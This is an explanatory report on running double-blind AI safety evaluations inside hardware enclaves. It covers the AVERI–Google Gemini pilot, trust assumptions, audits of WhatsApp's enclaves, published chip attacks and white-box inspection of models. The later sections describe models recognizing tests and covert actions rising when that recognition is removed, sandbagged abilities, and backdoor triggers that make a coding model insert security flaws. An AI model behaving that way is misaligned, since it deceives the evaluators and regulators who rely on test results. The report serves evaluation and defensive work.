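An enclave normally protects one customer from the owner of the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share the enclave, and each needs protection from the other. Encrypting the memory doesn't provide this, because the software inside has to read both the developer's weights and the evaluator's prompts. If either party writes part of that software, that part could copy the other party's data.

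Trask and colleagues introduce their solution with the millionaires' problem from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. One of them starts an enclave with a short, public program that accepts a number from each, announces who entered the larger one, deletes both numbers and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, use the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it, and send their numbers.

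Suppose Ana has $7 million and Ben has $5.5 million. The enclave outputs that Ana is richer. Ben learns only that Ana has more than $5.5 million, and Ana learns only that Ben has less than $7 million.

Repeated runs would reveal much more. If Ana knows that Ben has less than $16 million, she can enter false balances of $8 million, $4 million, $6 million and $5 million in turn. After four answers, she knows he has between $5 million and $6 million. Both parties therefore have to agree on the number of runs as well as the program.

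In the 2024 rehearsal, too, both sides could read all the code before approving it. They could also see the full architecture of GPT-2, which was already public. In a real evaluation, giving both sides this much access would reveal some of their secrets. The developer's inference code, the program that turns a prompt into an answer, shows how the model is built. The evaluator's code may show what the test is meant to detect and how it grades the answers.

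Trask and colleagues deal with this by letting each party black out sensitive lines of code. They reason that any secret program breaks down into small operations that aren't secret. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large grids of numbers, and public libraries such as PyTorch contain functions for this. The developer wants to hide which functions it uses and in what order, but has no reason to hide how multiplication works.

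The parties therefore draw up a list of approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave or write it where other software might send it out. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on the list. The other party sees the rest of the code and an attestation that the hidden lines passed the check.

### A worked example of hidden code

Take a toy model with two layers. Its inference code might look like this:

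```
x = to_numbers(prompt)
x = multiply(x, W1)
x = replace_negatives_with_zero(x)
x = multiply(x, W2)
return to_text(x)
```

W1 and W2 are grids of weights. The three middle lines give away the number of layers and what happens between them, so the developer hides them. The evaluator sees:

```
x = to_numbers(prompt)
[hidden lines: approved functions only]
return to_text(x)
```

If the developer adds a fourth hidden line, `send(prompt, developer_address)`, the tool finds the call to `send`, which isn't on the approved list, and rejects the code. The evaluator is protected from this line without having to read the hidden code.

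A developer might write its own function that leaks the prompt and name it `multiply` to match an approved function. The check therefore has to confirm that each name refers to the version in the public library, and the enclave's measurement has to cover that library. The list of approved functions also has to exclude any that save files, unless the parties know that nothing else will read those files.

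Even approved functions can leak data through their results. An evaluator could write hidden grading code that reads one of the model's weights, say 0.7312, and returns it as the test score. A ban on network functions wouldn't catch this, because grading code is supposed to return a number. Trask and colleagues therefore say that the evaluator's approved functions must not leak the developer's intellectual property. One way to meet this condition is to give the grading code the model's answers but no access to the weights. The developer can also restrict the form of the result. If the enclave may release only a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each run can reveal at most about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible results and 2^10 is 1,024.

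An approved list keeps the prompts secret by restricting where data can go, but it doesn't prevent hidden code from distorting the score. A developer could still use ordinary arithmetic to make its model more cautious whenever a prompt resembled a safety test.

### From agreement to shutdown

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the developer and the evaluator first agree to work together. The developer then assembles its weights and inference code, and the evaluator assembles its prompts and test code. They also need a legal agreement, which the enclave can't replace. It may have to cover, for example, who is liable for a leak and whether the evaluator can publish its findings.

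One party then launches the enclave and pays for it, which gives that party the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges. The AVERI test used a Google cloud machine with an Intel processor and one 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPU. The enclave starts with its operating system, drivers and PySyft, and holds no secrets yet.

Each party next uses PySyft to request the enclave's attestation and compares it with the software it expects. Trask and colleagues mention Google Colab, an online programming service, as one place to do this. An evaluator testing a Google model would do better to use its own computer, especially for the later upload. Otherwise its prompts would be stored unencrypted on a Google machine before they reached the enclave.

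If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, the developer can now put a mock model in the enclave for the evaluator to download, and the evaluator can do the same with a mock benchmark. If the model uses a standard interface for sending prompts and receiving answers, the developer can name the interface instead of supplying a mock model. MLCommons has published practice prompts that would work well as a mock benchmark, so the evaluator may not need to write one.

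A full trial with the mocks is worth the time even when it is optional, because once the programs are inside the sealed enclave, neither side can inspect the other's material to find out why one failed. A mistake in how the test code reads answers might even look like poor performance by the model. The trial should include awkward cases, such as an empty answer, a refusal and a reply that is far too long.

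The parties then upload their real files and their code, with any sensitive lines blacked out. In the 2024 rehearsal, they sent files to the enclave only after everyone had approved the program. In the newer procedure, they upload the files first, and the enclave holds them unused until both sides approve. If one side refuses, the other's secrets are already inside, so the parties should agree that a refusal leads to an immediate shutdown. In the AVERI test, Google's software loaded the uncompressed weights as the system started.

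Each party now downloads the other's redacted code, along with the attestation that the hidden lines passed the check, and decides whether to approve it. PySyft runs nothing until both approve. The review is the slow part, because someone has to understand the visible code well enough to notice what it might reveal. Reviewers should look especially closely at the lines where the developer's code interacts with the evaluator's, since secrets could leak there.

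Later tests may go faster. If neither side's code has changed, the hashes will still match, and the parties could agree to rely on an earlier review. A new version of the model might need only new weights. Trask and colleagues hope that standard procedures will eventually eliminate almost all the human work. That seems realistic for a fixed benchmark that evaluators run on many versions of a model, but much less so for a one-off investigation that needs new code in every round.

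Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test. In the AVERI test, Google's model server received prompts through Unix domain sockets, which let programs on the same computer exchange data without a network.

The parties choose in advance whether one or both will receive the result. Trask and colleagues' general design sends the evaluator only overall figures, but AVERI's staff decrypted the individual answers and graded them. AVERI could then spot problems that a single score would hide, such as a refusal that the grading software had counted as a harmful reply. It also meant AVERI saw the model's answers, as any paying customer would.

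OpenMined says Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. A developer in that position can't check the grading. That limit didn't matter much in a voluntary pilot, but a developer that could lose the right to sell its model would want a way to appeal. A reviewer whom both sides trust could regrade a sample of the answers, or the evaluator could show the developer a few prompts it is willing to retire.

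Finally, the enclave shuts down. Before it does, the parties have to save any evidence they want for a later dispute. In 2024 the system gave both organisations a shared log of everything that happened in the project. The log, the attestation and the hashes of the approved files would help an outsider confirm what ran, and none of them has to contain prompts or model weights.

### Where the pilot fell short of the design

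The largest gap concerned the hidden code. The approved-list method requires code built from public functions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite relies partly on Google's own functions. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing these with open-source equivalents would take too much engineering for this project, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor confirm that it called only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted the overall set-up.

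Isaac and colleagues nevertheless state flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Nothing suggests that the uninspected code copied any prompts. The model server also used a local connection, so it didn't need a network. But it may still have been able to use one, and an evaluator can rule that out only by inspecting the code or by showing that the rest of the enclave would block network access. AVERI relied on Google's good faith for some of the company's code. It also relied on Google to build the enclave's operating system and to sign and verify the attestation.

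This problem could easily recur, because developers write their own functions to make large models faster, and those functions may be among the secrets they most want to keep. A developer could prepare a slower version of its model using public functions, but the evaluator would then need evidence that both versions give the same answers. Alternatively, the developer could show its own functions to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

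The model was also small enough to fit on one GPU. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and that leaves no room for the calculations. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines with encrypted connections as their next step. In their account of the 2024 rehearsal, they warned that clusters bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

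The participants say that confidential computing slows the work by less than 5%, but they didn't measure this in the pilot. Trask and colleagues take the figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Wang and colleagues later measured losses of 15% and 17% on the same type of Google machine. Even so, Trask and colleagues are probably right that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They give no hours or costs for either in 2026, and the 28-minute rehearsal remains the only published timing.

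The participants published their method, but not a score, the number of prompts, or the share of answers that broke the benchmark's rules. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even a rough upper limit on the model's failure rate, or learn anything from the pilot about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. MLCommons itself cautions that even a good score on its benchmark doesn't make a model safe. The technical report also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. That is probably a slip or a difference in how the project numbers its documents, but anyone comparing scores would need to know which version AVERI used.

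Keeping the result private was reasonable because Google was trying an unfamiliar system and might not have taken part if it had risked a bad headline. The parties to later evaluations will need to publish more if the results are meant to inform customers or regulators. A developer that can see its scores before deciding whether to publish them will tend to publish only the good ones.

### What to settle before a run

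- **The claim.** Write down what the test should show, and identify the exact versions of the model and the benchmark by their hashes.
- **The sample.** Fix the number of prompts, how the evaluator will choose them and how many times the test may run. Decide how to count a run that crashes or produces no result.
- **The enclave.** Agree on who pays for it, who can switch it off and what happens if that party does so before the result is out.
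- **The checks.** Decide which attestation service to use and who will compare the measurements with the published software. An evaluator without the skills to do this should hire someone whom the developer didn't choose.
- **The hidden code.** Draw up the approved list, and make a separate, stricter list for any code that can influence what the evaluator receives. List every part that nobody outside the developer can inspect, and have the evaluator accept or reject each one in writing.
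- **The trial.** Run the complete test on mock files, including answers that are likely to confuse the grading software.
- **The approvals.** Name the people who can approve a run and give them a deadline. Specify which later changes need a fresh approval, so that correcting a typing error doesn't restart the whole process.
- **The output.** State exactly what will leave the enclave, in what format and for whom. If individual answers will leave, say who may read them and when that person must delete them.
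- **The grading.** Choose the graders, measure their error rate on public examples and give the developer a way to appeal that doesn't expose the whole benchmark.
- **The records.** Save the attestation, the approvals and the file hashes before shutdown, and decide who keeps them.
- **Publication.** Agree before the test on what will become public, whatever the score. ISED advises evaluators to share enough for readers to understand and trust a result. For a double-blind test, that means at least the number of prompts and failures, the grading method and a description of any code that nobody could inspect.
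- **Money and interests.** Disclose who paid for the work, and any funding or free services that the evaluator receives from the developer.

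## Who has to trust the hardware

With an enclave, the developer and the evaluator no longer have to trust each other with their secrets, but both have to trust the people who make, run and check the machine. In the Gemini pilot, which tested Google's own model, Google did several of those jobs.

### The people behind the guarantee

The maker of the main processor has the most power, because everyone relies on its certificates and on low-level code that only it can rebuild. Anyone who stole its certification keys could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, collect whatever both sides sent to it and sign any score.

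The GPU maker has similar power over the part of the machine where a large model runs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, explains that NVIDIA's H100 depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor to protect the whole system. Users therefore have to trust two chip makers. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models on the same kind of hardware as the pilot, explicitly assumes that both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU work as their makers describe.

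No later check can remove the need to trust a chip's designer. The chip has to process the data in readable form, so the designer can always build in a hidden channel for copying it out. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, their review of a different Google system for the security firm NCC Group.

The cloud operator should see only encrypted data. It can still measure how much data goes in and out, and it can switch the machine off. If the operator can exploit a flaw in the chip, it may be able to read everything.

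Some users check the signature on the chip's report themselves. Others rely on an attestation service, which checks the report and issues its own signed approval. If the service approves the wrong machine, its users will send their secrets to whoever controls that machine.

The developers of the enclave's software can leak data or change the score, by accident or on purpose. Anyone who can touch the server may also be able to tamper with it, including technicians, delivery staff and officials who can compel the operator to let them in.

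| Who | What they have to get right | What a failure could expose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor maker | Keep its keys secret and isolate the enclave properly | Weights, prompts and the truth of the result | The maker, or anyone who steals its keys or exploits a flaw |
| GPU maker | Protect data on the GPU and report the GPU's state honestly | Weights and prompts, and possibly the truth of the result | The maker, or anyone who exploits a flaw |
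| Cloud operator | Supply the agreed machine and keep it running | The size and timing of messages; everything, if the chip has a flaw it can exploit | The operator and its staff |
| Attestation service | Approve only genuine enclaves with the agreed software | Whatever a misled party sends, and the truth of the result | Whoever controls the wrongly approved machine |
| Authors of the enclave software | Write code that neither copies secrets out nor alters the score | Whatever their code can read, and the truth of the result | Whoever receives the copies or gains from a false score |
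| People with physical access | Leave the hardware alone | Weights, prompts and, if they obtain a signing key, the truth of the result | Those people, or whoever pays or compels them |

A failure matters only if it gives someone a secret they don't already have. When the developer also runs the cloud, a leak to the operator doesn't harm the developer, who already has the weights, but it could ruin the evaluator's benchmark.

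### The pilot's chain of trust

Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the enclave's operating system, and signed and verified the attestation reports. It also wrote model code that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI and MLCommons, whose prompts were at stake, needed Google to be honest in all these roles. They also had to trust Intel and NVIDIA.

Google took much less risk because its weights stayed in its own cloud, on chips from suppliers it already used. It mainly had to make sure that AVERI's test code and OpenMined's software did not reveal the weights. This arrangement probably made it easier for Google to take part, but it left most of the remaining risk with the owners of the prompts.

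Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave requires almost no trust, because the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break it. Their argument holds only if the provider can't exploit a flaw in the chip on its own and users have a trustworthy way to check all the software, which they lacked in the pilot.

Google could have read the prompts without help from Intel or NVIDIA. It could have hidden a copying function in the uninspected code and left a way for the copies to get out through the operating system, whose builds nobody else can reproduce. It could also have made its attestation service approve a machine running different software. Nothing suggests that Google did either. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's services required participants to trust the company more.

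The claim also doesn't account for a chip maker acting alone. A chip maker that built a hidden channel into its chips, as Anderson and colleagues describe, might not need the cloud provider's cooperation.

The enclave still protected AVERI against accidents, such as prompts passing unnoticed from a log into a training set. In the pilot, a leak would probably have required someone to tamper with the system deliberately, and perhaps several people to keep quiet about it.

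Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google system that processes data from people's phones. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but none against a decision by Google "as a whole organization". Google paid for the review, which did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform, so the review is only indirect evidence about the pilot.

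Private AI Compute runs its models on chips that Google designs. In a double-blind evaluation on those chips, Google would be both the cloud provider and the chip maker, so breaking confidentiality would not require two companies to collude.

A later test could reduce the dependence on Google in two ways. The evaluators could check Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures themselves, which would take little work, or the parties could rent the enclave from another cloud company. But the largest cloud companies also sell AI, so Google would be putting its weights in a competitor's data center.

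### What auditors found in WhatsApp's enclaves

Meta uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to run AI features, such as summaries, on WhatsApp messages without being able to read the messages. It hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of work and 28 issues, eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

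Two of the high-severity issues involved data that the enclave's measurement did not cover, so the attestation would still have looked valid if an attacker had tampered with that data. The system read some configuration files after calculating the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load harmful code. The system also accepted a description of the computer's hardware from the cloud's software, which could have supplied a false one to gain access to protected memory.

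Meta fixed the first problem by restricting what the configuration files could contain, and the second by making the start-up software verify the hardware description. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes from these cases that an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave loads data after it starts, including the weights, prompts and test settings. A setting that shortens the model's replies could therefore change the score without changing the start-up measurement. The parties should hash the loaded files too and include the hashes in the final attestation. In the pilot, the enclave loaded verification keys and security settings along with Google's weights. Trask and colleagues do not say whether the attestation covered them.

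Some of the other high-severity issues arose because the system skipped checks that the hardware already supported. It did not verify the GPU's attestation, even though the GPU ran the model. It accepted old attestation reports, and it accepted any version number that the processor's firmware (its built-in software) reported, without comparing that number with AMD's signed certificate. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the software.

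Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It left eight low-severity or informational issues unresolved and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built and deployed the system rather than from the idea of an enclave, and that other teams were likely to make the same mistakes.

NCC Group (2025), which separately reviewed the same service and reported 21 findings, emphasized the hardware more. It noted that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records". It also said that outsiders could fully verify the system only if every file were open source and covered by attestation.

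It is encouraging that Meta could fix the most serious problems found in these audits before anyone relied on the system. But experienced engineers at a rich company had missed them, and it took outside specialists to find them. Trask and colleagues report that outsiders validated how Google builds the enclave's operating system, but they do not report a comparable audit of the pilot's whole set-up.

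### Known failures of the chips

Researchers have also broken the hardware's own protections. The pilot used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Intel's older enclave technology is SGX, and AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

In June 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* argued that enclave designers should count people with physical access among the attackers they defend against. Three attacks made public that year supported the argument. On older servers, WireTap broke SGX, and Battering RAM broke both SGX and SEV-SNP. The third attack, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail*, affected newer servers. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers could extract secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could also undermine NVIDIA's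 GPU attestation and run AI work without protection.

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000, and KU Leuven put the cost of its Battering RAM device at under 50 euros.

The follow-up attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) required one brief visit to the server and control of the software that runs it. On TDX, the researchers could read a protected machine's memory and make a machine with harmful software pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional, stricter memory setting would protect other customers' machines from this tampering but would not prevent the forged attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that they were the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks had only read data. The effect on AMD was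 more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes one that researchers claim could let a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from protected machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that two more, both affecting AMD, let a malicious host read protected data. *Mior* (2026) also describes altering that data and forging valid attestation reports.

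| Attack | Technology affected | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Physical | Secrecy, including that of attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Secrecy and integrity of memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPU attestation | Physical | Secrecy and attestation |
| TDXRay (2026) | Intel TDX | Control of the host's software | Secrecy |
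| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Integrity; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software, including its start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Secrecy |

A cloud operator has every kind of access in the table, so the claim that it would need the chip maker's help is wrong about the hardware as well as the pilot's software. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data by physically inspecting the memory, but the TEE.fail researchers had extracted keys from TDX the year before.

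The vendors mostly replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope and lists three generations of Intel Xeon server processors to which the research applied. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, the sets of attackers their products are meant to withstand.

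AMD and Intel treated software attacks differently. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD assigned a CVE to the Skyfall attack. Intel responded to TDXRay by saying that developers of enclave software can prevent the problem by following Intel's guidelines. An evaluator can't confirm that they have followed them without inspecting the code, and AVERI couldn't inspect part of Google's.

Buyers may not know about these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide, repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but Intel's and AMD's own statements contradict this claim.

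### Guards, updates and rebuilding

Several of these attacks begin with physical access to the server, so the obvious remedy is to guard it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and that removing a major root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changes to the processor itself. Physical security is therefore the main defence for the chips now in use.

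Guards protect a machine only from people their employer wants to keep out, so Google's guards would not have protected AVERI from Google. If the developer owns the data centre, the evaluator needs its own inspector or tamper-evident seals on the server. Alternatively, the parties could put the server in a building that neither controls. Protection has to begin before the server arrives, because someone could tamper with its parts during delivery, as De Meulemeester and colleagues warn.

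The parties also need to know that they are connected to the guarded server. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and confirms that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't show where the chip is. heise online's *Writing Help* explains that an attacker who had compromised any AMD processor of the right type elsewhere could have used it to impersonate WhatsApp's system. Intel suggests that owners identify the machines they control by the certificates those machines present during attestation. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for theirs.

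Even that may not be enough if the connection is weak. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted internet connection. With this method, a user could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's WhatsApp system was among those affected.

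Requiring a minimum firmware version helps against flaws that the chip maker has already fixed. Trail of Bits warned that compromised firmware can misreport its version, so the parties have to check the version against the maker's certificate. However, DDRop worked on an up-to-date system, and no simple software patch can fix it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors. Someone with that seed could presumably make an old version look new, so a minimum version would prove little about those chips.

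Updates also can't undo a leak. If someone finds a flaw a month after a test, the evaluator can repeat the test on a repaired machine with new questions, but the developer can't recover weights that somebody has already copied.

Independent rebuilding instead lets outsiders detect hidden changes to the enclave's software. Trail of Bits rated its absence in the WhatsApp system a high-severity issue, and Meta still had difficulty achieving full reproducibility after the audit. Google might be able to publish everything for the pilot's operating system except the signatures that require its private keys. Outsiders could then rebuild the rest and confirm that only the signatures differed. Rebuilding would not protect against a faulty chip or an unmeasured settings file.

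A larger model also means more software that others need to check. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers who use several linked Blackwell GPUs can't yet include the program that manages the links, or its settings, in their attestation evidence. The cloud operator runs that program. Testing a model larger than Flash-Lite could therefore leave more unmeasured than the pilot did.

An evaluator in AVERI's position would gain most from checking the chip makers' signatures itself and insisting on software that outsiders can rebuild, because Google could have exploited those gaps without touching a server. Guarding the machine is the next most useful change, but it costs more because someone has to be on site.

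### Running the same test on several makers' chips

If the parties don't fully trust any one chip maker, they can run the same test in an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave and compare the scores. A forger would then have to break both enclaves to fake matching scores. But both enclaves hold the weights and prompts, so a thief could steal them by breaking either one.

Suppose someone has a probability q of breaking any one maker's protection unnoticed, and that the makers' flaws are unrelated. With k makers:

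Chance of forging every result = q^k

Chance of a leak from at least one machine = 1 − (1 − q)^k, or about kq when q is small

If q is 1%, chosen only for illustration, the numbers are:

| Makers | Chance that someone forges every result | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

A second maker makes forgery a hundred times less likely and nearly doubles the chance of a leak.

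The real gain would be smaller, because the two makers' chips share weaknesses. Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD. If both machines are in one company's data centre, the same technician can reach them. If both use NVIDIA GPUs and the same test program, one flaw in the GPUs or the program could corrupt both scores. A 0.5% chance of a shared failure would make the risk of forgery at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% in the table.

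The pilot also used chips from two makers, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but each did a different part of the same job. Both chips handled the secrets, so the parties had to trust both makers, and they had no second result to check against the first.

Even without tampering, scores may also differ slightly between chips, so the parties must agree in advance on how large a difference to accept. If they allow two points, someone who controls one machine can move its score by up to two points without being detected. The parties also need a rule for larger differences. If a larger difference cancels the test, a party that expects a bad result has a reason to sabotage one of the machines.

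In theory, running a multi-party computation across several makers' chips could improve secrecy as well. A thief would then have to break into all or most of the machines. Anderson and colleagues consider this infeasible for now, because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

One compromise is to run the whole test on one machine and repeat only part of it on another. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator could send 100 randomly chosen ones to the second machine, so that a leak there would expose only a tenth of the benchmark. The developer would still have to put all its weights on the second machine, which needs them to answer even one prompt. A developer that fears theft more than a forged score should therefore prefer one well-guarded machine. Using several machines makes more sense when the weights are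 less sensitive and the main dispute is over whether the score is genuine.

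## Examining a model's internals without copying it

An enclave that runs a fixed list of prompts and releases a score shows how the model behaved, but not what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer. Some claims depend on those internal steps, which outside evaluators can rarely examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, name METR and the British and US government institutes among the few organisations that sometimes get more access than customers.

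### Questions that answers can't settle

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal for studying models inside enclaves, lists three things that black-box tests can't reliably detect: suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed.

A developer might train its model to forget how to make a pathogen, after which the model answers questions about it wrongly. The model would give the same wrong answers if it still had the knowledge and had only learned not to use it. The difference matters if the weights leak, because a thief could recover the knowledge by retraining a model that still had it. A programming model might also have a covert mechanism that makes it insert security flaws when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A random sample of prompts would almost never contain that phrase.

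Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internals found unspoken signs of recognition 6.5% of the time. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

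Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests and that this materially affects every black-box result. The figures do not fully support this conclusion. A model that recognises a test and still completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it. The argument is much stronger for good results, since a model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. Apollo and AVERI both evaluate models and would benefit from deeper access.

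### Four ways of looking inside

As a model processes text, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These lists are the model's activations. To find out whether a model classifies some prompts as tests, an evaluator can record its activations on prompts that look like tests and on ordinary prompts, and compare the averages. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for the test-like prompts and (1, 2) for the ordinary ones. If a new prompt gives (4, 3), its first number is closer to 5 than to 1, which suggests that the model classifies the prompt as a test. Researchers call this kind of detector a probe. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a probe usually takes a weighted sum of them.

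A probe may have picked up something else that test prompts share, such as their formal style. Steering helps check this. The evaluator changes the activations while the model is running, for instance by subtracting 3 from the first number to get (1, 3). If the model then behaves worse, recognising the test was probably making it behave better. Anthropic suppressed such signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. But steering can also disrupt a model, so the evaluator should repeat the experiment with random changes of the same size.

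A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. If the output is 3a + 5b, the gradient is (3, 5), because raising a by one adds 3 and raising b by one adds 5. Evaluators can use gradients to find which words in a prompt most influenced an answer, or to search for a secret trigger phrase more efficiently than by guessing.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model helps show whether the developer really removed dangerous knowledge. The evaluator trains the copy briefly on related text that does not contain the dangerous answers. If the copy then gives those answers, the original probably still had the knowledge. The same method can bring out suppressed abilities, as it did in the sandbagging exercise. Giving the same training to a model that never learned the material helps show whether the training itself taught the answers.

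### Instruments inside an enclave

The 2026 proposal has three parts. An enclave holds the weights. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the evaluator take measurements without receiving the weights. A controlled output channel limits what the evaluator can take away.

With such an interface, an evaluator studying whether a model recognizes tests could request activations from the middle of the model, run a probe on them inside the enclave, and take away one score per prompt. A standard set of functions would also let reviewers assess each function once and let evaluators run the same study on several developers' models. Trask and colleagues plan a related feature for their own system that would run code while hiding the model's architecture from the evaluator.

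The proposal includes a formal threat model. Its output channel is meant to limit extraction, in which an evaluator uses permitted measurements to work out the developer's secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written with help from 39 experts and support from Google, lists a broader range of threats, including theft of the model, reconstruction of the developer's methods, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work ends.

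An enclave handles some of these risks well. It shuts down after the test, which ends the evaluator's access. An evaluator who alters a copy inside it can't affect the model that customers use. It would also prevent a leak like the one Hurel and colleagues describe, in which Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. But someone who stole an evaluator's login details could still request the same measurements as the evaluator.

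The proposal describes three deployment layouts, each distributing trust differently, to get as many developers as possible to take part. As with any enclave, the choice of host largely determines who bears the remaining risk. If the developer hosts the enclave, as in the Gemini pilot, the evaluator bears most of that risk. If anyone else hosts it, some of the risk shifts to the developer.

### What exists so far

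The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for production and the instrument interface as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested. The enclave technology is fast enough for production, but the attacks on Intel and AMD chips in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on whether it is secure enough.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried part of a similar design. Its researchers ran vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK's AI Security Institute for studying models' internals, in enclaves supplied by the company Tinfoil. They used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who describe the work on Tinfoil's website, report that confidential mode added 33% to 38% overhead.

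Most of that slowdown comes from how vllm-lens works. Confidential mode delays each command to the GPU. Ordinary software limits the delay by recording the hundreds of commands needed for a token and replaying them as one. vllm-lens turns this recording off because it has to copy out activations between layers, which a replayed recording doesn't allow.

| Set-up | Time without confidential mode | Time with confidential mode | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
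|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Recording turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | Not given |
| Recording turned off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

The times seem to come from a second model, because the GLM-5.1 percentages appear separately. They also show a larger slowdown than the headline figure. The full set-up in confidential mode took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary software outside that mode. Most of that delay would occur even without an enclave, since turning off the recording alone makes the model about 3.6 times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under study.

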